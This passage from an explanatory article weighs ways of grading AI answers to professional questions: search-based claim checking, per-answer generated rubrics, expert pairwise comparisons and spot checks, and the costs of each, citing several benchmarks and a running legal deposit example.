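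Farrow and colleagues also tried looking up each claim, much as the checkers tested on REVEAL did. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this method selected the planted error for checking 88.7% of the time and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, but a doctor would still have many flags to dismiss or investigate.

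### Writing a new rubric for each answer

A fixed rubric may not cover every fault, so a model could read the answer first and write criteria to suit it. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write the criteria and another to use each criterion to score the answer, explain the score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. In the deposit example, the first model might read the advice to sue the agent and add a criterion about whom to sue.

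Two people experienced in designing rubrics compared these with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 answers, rating each from 1 to 5:

| | Fixed list | New rubric for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to this answer | 3.33 | 3.97 |
| Coverage of the important faults | 4.03 | 4.24 |

The objection is about coverage, which improved by only 0.21 points. The fixed list was also a weak baseline because it was the same for every question. A lawyer's rubric for the deposit case would have been a harder test.

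CriticGen's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the reference scores, but GPT-5 wrote the reference scores, and the researchers kept only the cases in which two other models gave the same score. The correlation shows that a small model can learn to score like larger ones, but not that its scores are right. GPT-5 also judged the rewritten answers and rated 73% of them as better. All the training questions involved mathematics or general reasoning, so the results may not apply to professional work.

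When a model writes a new rubric for each answer, the rubric omits any fact the model lacks. A model missing the fact that the agent never held the deposit, for example, will not write a criterion about it. Separate rubrics also make scores harder to compare, because two answers to the same question are no longer scored against the same criteria.

*RubricCraft* (2026) proposes a more modest method that keeps one rubric for everyone. It compares many answers to the same task and looks for important differences that no criterion covers. For example, if some answers name the landlord and others the agent, the rubric needs another criterion. The method would miss an error that every answer shares, but it uses real mistakes instead of relying on the rubric author's foresight.

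### Having experts read some of the answers

An expert who reads a whole answer can object to anything in it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a rubric leaves out. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For some tasks, 51 practising lawyers scored the answers against a rubric that other legal experts had written. For others, they read two answers and chose the better one.

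When the lawyers chose between two answers, their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric scores (counting ties as half) and 50% for guessing. Choosing between two answers took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring a single answer took 4.7. The paper reports average rank correlations of 0.91 for choices and 0.15 for rubrics, but these exaggerate the difference because each ranking has only three places.

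Much of the advantage may come from length, since the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. If that share holds for all the comparisons, only about 56% of choices would match the intended order once the part associated with length is removed, hardly better than the rubrics. A thorough legal analysis does need more room, so a preference for longer answers is not purely a bias. But the study is much weaker evidence for lawyers' overall impressions than the headline figures suggest.

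Spot checks also find few rare faults. If 2% of answers contain a serious error that no criterion covers, an expert who reads 50 answers and never misses an error has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The clinician who took the test in FindTheFlaws rejected only 71 of 160 flawed solutions, and at that rate the chance drops to 36%. Experts would do better to choose which answers they read, for example high-scoring answers that a search-based checker has flagged.

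### The work left for experts, and its cost

Experts write the criteria, and paying them to do so seems worthwhile. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a benchmark in which replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%.

Experts also settle disputes about the criteria. Reviewers of Wang and colleagues' rubrics marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. In PRBench, a second group of experts accepted 93.9% of the final criteria as accurate and relevant. This check could reveal bad criteria but not missing ones, because the experts only had to agree or disagree with those listed.

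Finally, they audit the judge by marking a sample of answers themselves. Two experts did this for 101 tasks in PRBench. In ProfBench, two more experts re-marked 1,127 verdicts. An audit should report serious criteria separately. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, found that GPT-5 agreed with physicians more closely on negative criteria (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on positive ones (0.77), a difference that an overall figure would have hidden.

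The published costs show how much cheaper it is to apply a rubric than to write one:

| Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Writing a ProfBench task and its criteria, and marking three answers | 10 to 20 hours |
| Writing a reference answer and criteria for *LexRubric* | $44 to $74 for each of three experts |
| Comparing pieces of work in GDPval | Over an hour per comparison |
| Marking half of ProfBench with an open judge model | $0.70 |

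The first row comes to between 800 and 1,600 hours for ProfBench's 80 tasks. The cheap judge, gpt-oss-120b, did as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost $41. Generating the answers costs more than marking them with gpt-oss-120b. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full run of ProfBench with o3 at $48, and of a full run of HealthBench at up to $300.

However, experts also have to spend time keeping the rubric up to date. If the legislature cut the time for returning a deposit from 30 days to 21, a lawyer would have to rewrite the first criterion, or the judge model would keep giving credit to answers that state the old law.
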